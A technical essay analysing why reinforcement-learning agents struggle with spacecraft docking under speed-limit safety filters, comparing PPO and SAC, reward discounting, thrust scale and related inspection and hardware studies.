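During training, the last two rows apply only to agents with a penalty. From a typical start at 125 m, the deputy can earn 1.31 points for its approach and 1 for docking.

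### The speed limit makes the flight long

A deputy that flies exactly at the limit slows down as it gets closer. From 150 m, it reaches the docking region after

$$t = \frac{1}{2n}\,\ln\frac{0.2 + 2n \cdot 150}{0.2 + 2n \cdot 20} \approx 363 \text{ seconds}$$

Without the limit, the spacecraft could accelerate at full thrust for half the distance and brake at full thrust for the rest. One thruster accelerates a 12 kg craft at 0.083 m/s², so the trip would take 79 seconds, with a top speed of 3.3 m/s.

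The test results show that filtered agents fly at the limit. A flight at the limit, including the initial acceleration, takes about 313 seconds when averaged over the random starting distances. In two dimensions, PPO agents trained with a projection filter and no penalty took 327 seconds with the explicit filter and 329 with the implicit one. The filter changed their action on 88 percent of steps. With the filter off, the same agents' episodes lasted 137 and 124 seconds and ended more often in failure than in docking.

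Agents trained with a correction penalty flew more slowly than they had to. With the explicit switching filter, they took 710 seconds, averaging about 0.15 m/s. They probably kept their speed down because their own random thrusts could push them over the limit, and a single step over it loses as much reward as 8 m of approach gains.

### What the docking bonus is worth at the start

PPO used a discount factor of 0.988633 for docking, so a reward loses half its value every 61 steps. If the deputy starts at 150 m and flies at the speed limit, the final +1 reward is worth 0.016 at the start, whereas it would be worth 0.41 for the 79-second sprint.

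The agent also earns a reward for each metre, so the bonus is only part of its total reward. The table shows the total discounted reward for each of three flights from 150 m, excluding safety penalties.

| Flight | Time | Approach | Ending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thrust, then full braking, and docks | 79 s | 1.05 | +0.41 | 1.46 |
| Full thrust all the way, and crashes | 56 s | 1.07 | −0.53 | 0.55 |
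| At the speed limit, and docks | 363 s | 0.47 | +0.02 | 0.48 |

Under this reward, crashing into the chief at 4.7 m/s scores slightly higher than docking within the speed limit, which helps explain why agents trained without a filter or penalty were reckless. The speeding penalty reverses this ranking because it subtracts at least 0.1 points per step, while even the sprint's top speed earns only 0.04.

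A filter rules out the first two flights. At the start, the agent must then choose between docking and crashing at the end of a slow flight, and their scores differ by only 0.03 points out of about half a point.

Discounting the docking bonus can hardly explain why an agent fails to brake at the end. The agent doesn't have to decide at the start how it will arrive. The reward for each metre leads it to the edge of the docking region, and ten seconds before arrival the bonus is still worth 0.89. Discounting matters more for an agent that never gets close, because such an agent has almost no incentive to seek the bonus.

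The agent is also slow to learn how early actions affect docking. With the study's setting of $\lambda = 0.904$, generalized advantage estimation gives the temporal-difference error from 50 steps later a weight of only 0.4 percent, so advantage estimates for earlier steps depend on the critic having learned the value of docking. The critic sees few examples, because a batch of 10,564 steps holds about 15 flights of 700 seconds, and so at most 15 dockings.

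### The pendulum needs no foresight

For the pendulum, the listed discount factor and $\lambda$ are both 0.0. With these values, the advantage of a torque is the immediate reward minus the critic's prediction of it, so nothing that happens more than a twentieth of a second later affects the PPO update.

That would be hopeless in most control problems, but it works here. The reward for each step is

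$$r = 5 - \left(\theta^2 + 0.1\,\omega^2 + 0.001\,u^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle from upright, $\omega$ the angular velocity and $u$ the torque. Hamilton and colleagues calculate the reward after the rod has moved, so the torque affects it at once. For small angles, the torque that maximizes the immediate reward is about

$$u = -5.8\,\theta - 4.7\,\omega$$

Canceling gravity takes a torque of $5\theta$, so this ordinary balancing controller is just strong enough to bring the rod slowly back to upright. Over 200 steps from the study's random starting positions, it would earn about 988 of the 1,000 possible points. The PPO agents that recorded their proposed actions averaged between 987.3 and 988.0, so they had evidently learned a very similar controller. The match also suggests that the zero in the settings is not a misprint.

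An agent with a discount factor of zero would learn nothing useful about approaching the chief. In the published update rule, thrust changes the deputy's velocity at the next step and its position only at the step after that. The current step's reward for getting closer therefore doesn't depend on the current action.

### Exploring at the edge

At full thrust, the deputy reaches the speed limit in 4.9 seconds from a start at 100 m and 6.1 seconds from 150 m. An untrained policy that picks each thrust uniformly between −1 and 1 N takes longer, because random thrusts partly cancel. Even so, in two dimensions the deputy's typical speed reaches the limit after about 45 seconds, less than a twentieth of the longest possible episode. From then on, the filter has to keep correcting the policy's thrusts.

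The docking agent therefore does much of its early exploring where action aliasing is worst. It also has no incentive to leave that region, because the fastest permitted approach runs along the boundary of the safe set. The pendulum's goal, by contrast, lies in the middle of its safe set.

The filter also doesn't ensure a safe docking speed over the last few metres. At 20 m the speed limit is 0.24 m/s, but docking requires 0.2 m/s or less, so a deputy can obey the limit to the end, never trigger a perfect filter, and still crash. Half a second of full thrust removes the difference, but the agent has to learn to go slower than the filter requires, and its only signal is the crash. This makes docking harder but not impossible, since most two-dimensional agents behind a projection filter did learn to slow down enough.

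A later version of the task closes this gap by using a docking region with a 10 m radius and a speed limit that falls to exactly 0.2 m/s at the region's edge.

### Are the thrusters too weak?

Weak thrusters would be a simple explanation, and the safety proof by Dunlap and colleagues gives some reason to suspect them, because it compares an acceleration with a force. Their formula for the acceleration needed to enforce the speed limit is

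$$(3n^2 + 2n\nu_1 + \nu_1^2)\,R + (2n + \nu_1)\,\nu_0$$

where $\nu_1$ is the slope of the limit, $\nu_0$ is the docking speed and $R$ is the greatest distance. The proof used a distance of 10 km. For the learning task, with a slope of $2n$ and a distance of 150 m, the formula gives 0.0026 m/s². The thrusters provide 0.083, about 32 times as much, so they are not the problem.

The thrusters may be too strong. Once the deputy is up to speed, staying at the speed limit never takes more than about 0.03 N. If the policy explores with a standard deviation of 0.5 N, its random thrusts are about 16 times larger than the forces it has to learn.

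In *Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls*, Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2024) trained PPO agents without a filter on the later, three-dimensional version of docking. Some agents could choose any thrust up to a maximum, while others had to pick from a list of values for each axis. For each setting, ten agents trained for 5 million steps and then flew 100 test cases each.

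The published success rates are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. On a yes-or-no outcome, this exaggerates differences. For example, if 535 of 1,000 flights succeed, the middle 500 contain 285 successes, so the published rate is 57 percent instead of 53.5 percent. The table shows both figures for some of the settings.

| Thrusts available on each axis | Published success | Share of all flights | Time | Relative fuel use |
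|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any, up to 1 N | 57% | 54% | 1,781 s | 1.1 |
| Any, up to 0.1 N | 84% | 67% | 1,497 s | 1 |
| 3 values, up to 1 N | 0% | at most 25% | 2,000 s | 0.8 |
| 101 values, up to 1 N | 100% | at least 75% | 672 s | 25 |
| 9 values, from 0.001 to 1 N and zero | 100% | at least 75% | 876 s | 3.7 |
| 5 values, up to 0.1 N | 100% | at least 75% | 886 s | 6.6 |

The table gives fuel only as a ratio because the published amounts are physically impossible. The published figure for the agents with 101 values is a speed change of 293 m/s in 672 seconds, but full thrust on all three axes would produce at most 168 m/s in that time.

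Cutting the maximum thrust to a tenth helped the agents with continuous control, which is consistent with their random thrusts having been too coarse. Precision also mattered for agents that chose from a fixed set of thrust values. With evenly spaced values and a maximum of 1 N, their published success rate was zero when the smallest thrust was 0.33 N, 52 percent at 0.2 N, 80 percent at 0.1 N and 100 percent at 0.067 N. However, agents with 51 values up to 0.1 N docked in only 4 percent of flights by the same measure, so finer control didn't always help.

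Hamilton and colleagues' conclusion that continuous thrust is best for docking holds only if saving fuel matters more than arriving. The agents with continuous thrust approached the chief (the target spacecraft) slowly, taking about four times the minimum time the speed limit allows, and many probably ran out of time.

### How much of the difficulty is the reward?

The strongest evidence that the reward matters comes from SAC, which learned to balance the pendulum but almost never docked. In two dimensions, its success rate stayed below 6 percent with every filter and every way of training, whether the filter was on or off during testing. In three dimensions, its highest rate was 11 percent, excluding the implicit projection filter, which appears to have been broken.

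SAC failed differently from PPO. SAC agents trained with a violation penalty seldom crashed, but they hardly approached the chief, and nearly all their episodes lasted close to the full 1,000 seconds. With the implicit switching filter, for example, their average return was 0.30, which corresponds to ending about 24 m closer to the chief than they started.

That estimate leaves out any penalty for running out of time, although the reward table lists a deduction of 1 point. PPO's results support leaving it out. One group docked in 68 percent of episodes and had an average return of 1.74, but its return could not have been above about 1.68 if every failure had lost a point. Hovering at a safe distance until the episode ended therefore carried no penalty.

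The scale of the rewards may explain why SAC did worse than PPO. The long horizon does not, because SAC's discount factor was slightly higher than PPO's, at 0.99. SAC's bonus for randomness apparently has a weight of 0.2 here, so halving the standard deviation of one thrust would reduce the bonus by 0.14 points per step. Flying toward the chief at the speed limit earns at most 0.006 points per step, over 20 times less, so the agent can gain more from random thrusts than from progress. On the pendulum, the reward can change by more than half a point as the angle changes, so the bonus matters less.

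The docking task's designers chose its rewards for PPO, and SAC can learn to steer a spacecraft when the reward suits it. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) used SAC to turn a spacecraft to a target direction while keeping a telescope away from a bright object such as the Sun. Their agent earned up to 1 point per step as it got closer to the target direction, and 9 more for every step it spent within a quarter of a degree of it. A one-off docking bonus gives an agent far less to learn from. Yang and Ben-Larbi also made the reorientation task harder in stages, beginning with turns of up to 25 degrees.

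Turning a spacecraft is a different task from docking, so this result doesn't prove that a better reward would make SAC succeed at docking. Even with a penalty of up to 10 points per step for pointing the telescope near the forbidden direction, the reward alone could not guarantee safety in the simulations. A barrier filter, added only at deployment, kept the telescope out of the forbidden zone.

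### Tested and untested explanations

Experiments support only some of these explanations. The clearest result comes from the study by Hamilton and colleagues, where adding a penalty for speeding to the reward raised PPO's docking success even without a filter. The experiments with different thrusts also directly support the claim that precise control matters, although they used another version of the task.

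The other explanations follow from the published constants. The speed limit makes the flight four to five times longer, and the discount shrinks the final bonus, but no experiment in these studies measured how much either slows learning. Nor did any experiment measure how learning is affected by exploration at the boundary, the gap between the speed limit and the docking speed, or the size of SAC's randomness bonus. Comparing docking with the pendulum can't separate these effects, because the two tasks differ in all these respects at once.

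Two changes to the docking task would separate the possible causes of its difficulty. Using a discount factor of 0.998 would raise the starting value of the bonus received after 363 steps from 0.016 to 0.48. Lowering the speed limit to 0.2 m/s at 20 m would remove the arrival gap. Neither change affects the thrusters or the filter's method, so any improvement would be easy to attribute.

The agent's observations could also be a factor. In the original task, the agent observes only its position and velocity, so it has to work out its distance, speed and speed limit itself. The later version provides the speed and the speed limit directly, but no experiment compared the two versions.

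The closest evidence comes from a different task, *inspection*, in which the deputy flies around the chief to view 99 points on its surface while the Sun lights them. Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Observation Space Design Choices on Training Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents with different combinations of three extra observations. An agent that knew the Sun's angle and the direction of the nearest unseen points used about a quarter as much fuel as one with none of the extra observations, though it succeeded slightly less often in seeing every point. By the interquartile mean, adding only a count of the points seen so far cut success from 83 to 4 percent and quadrupled fuel use. Measuring positions from the deputy instead of the chief made little difference.

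### When the constraints help with the task

A filter can also speed up learning in spacecraft inspection. In *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024) trained PPO agents to control both the position and the orientation of the deputy. A projection filter enforced limits on distance, speed, direction, temperature and battery charge, with slack for when the limits conflicted.

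At the start of training, filtered agents inspected almost all the points, while unfiltered ones saw very few. The filter stopped them from crashing, drifting away or running out of power, each of which ends the episode. It also kept the camera from facing the Sun, where it would have a poor view of lit points. In this inspection task, following most of the constraints also helps the agent reach its goal. The exception is a speed limit like the one in docking, which was also the limit that unfiltered agents broke most.

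By the end, both groups completed the inspection, and the filter had a cost:

| Trained and tested | Time | Fuel | Return | Steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without a filter | 3,031 s | 10.9 m/s | 2.15 | 4.7% |
| With a filter | 3,264 s | 15.9 m/s | 2.02 | 0.2% |

Some of the extra fuel is needed to obey the limits. The rest could come from agents learning to rely on the filter, since they weren't penalized when it corrected their actions. The results don't separate these two causes because the study tested each agent only in the setting it had trained in.

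The agent chose an action every 10 seconds, while the filter checked and corrected it every second. The same timing could help a docking agent, because a flight at the speed limit would take about 36 decisions instead of 363. With the original discount factor, the final bonus would then be worth 0.66 at the start. The filter would still react quickly enough to keep the deputy safe, but fine corrections near the chief might be harder.

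### Hardware tests and recent docking work

So far, the hardware tests have taken place on the ground. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a three-year program at the Air Force Research Laboratory that tested trained inspection policies and barrier filters on drones. A computer simulates the orbits, and the drones fly the resulting paths at a smaller scale. In the most demanding tests, the drones' measured positions were fed back to the policy and filter, exposing both to real disturbances. The agent kept performing its task and stayed within its limits. These tests subject the control software to realistic noise, but they don't test the motion of a real spacecraft.

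The program also timed the software on processors meant for space, which are much slower than ordinary ones. The trained networks and most versions of the filter took well under 2 milliseconds per decision. The filter ran faster when the policy proposed safe actions, so a policy that doesn't depend on its filter also saves computation.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a proof, by the program's team and researchers at Stanford, that one trained network for two-dimensional docking always reaches the chief from anywhere in a bounded region and never arrives too fast. No filter test can provide this guarantee. The network is safe without a filter, at least in the simulated physics. The method works only for small networks with few inputs and simple dynamics, so it does not replace filters on larger tasks.

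Another way around the learning problem is to avoid trial and error. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, trained networks to imitate an expert solver. The solver supplies good actions at every step, so the network doesn't have to trace a distant reward back to an early thrust. In one task, the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. A language model ran the experiments one at a time, choosing the training settings for each. The resulting policy stayed out of the zone with every random seed, while a random search over the same settings found no policy that satisfied the constraints. Docking was therefore sensitive to the training settings even when the network had an expert to imitate.
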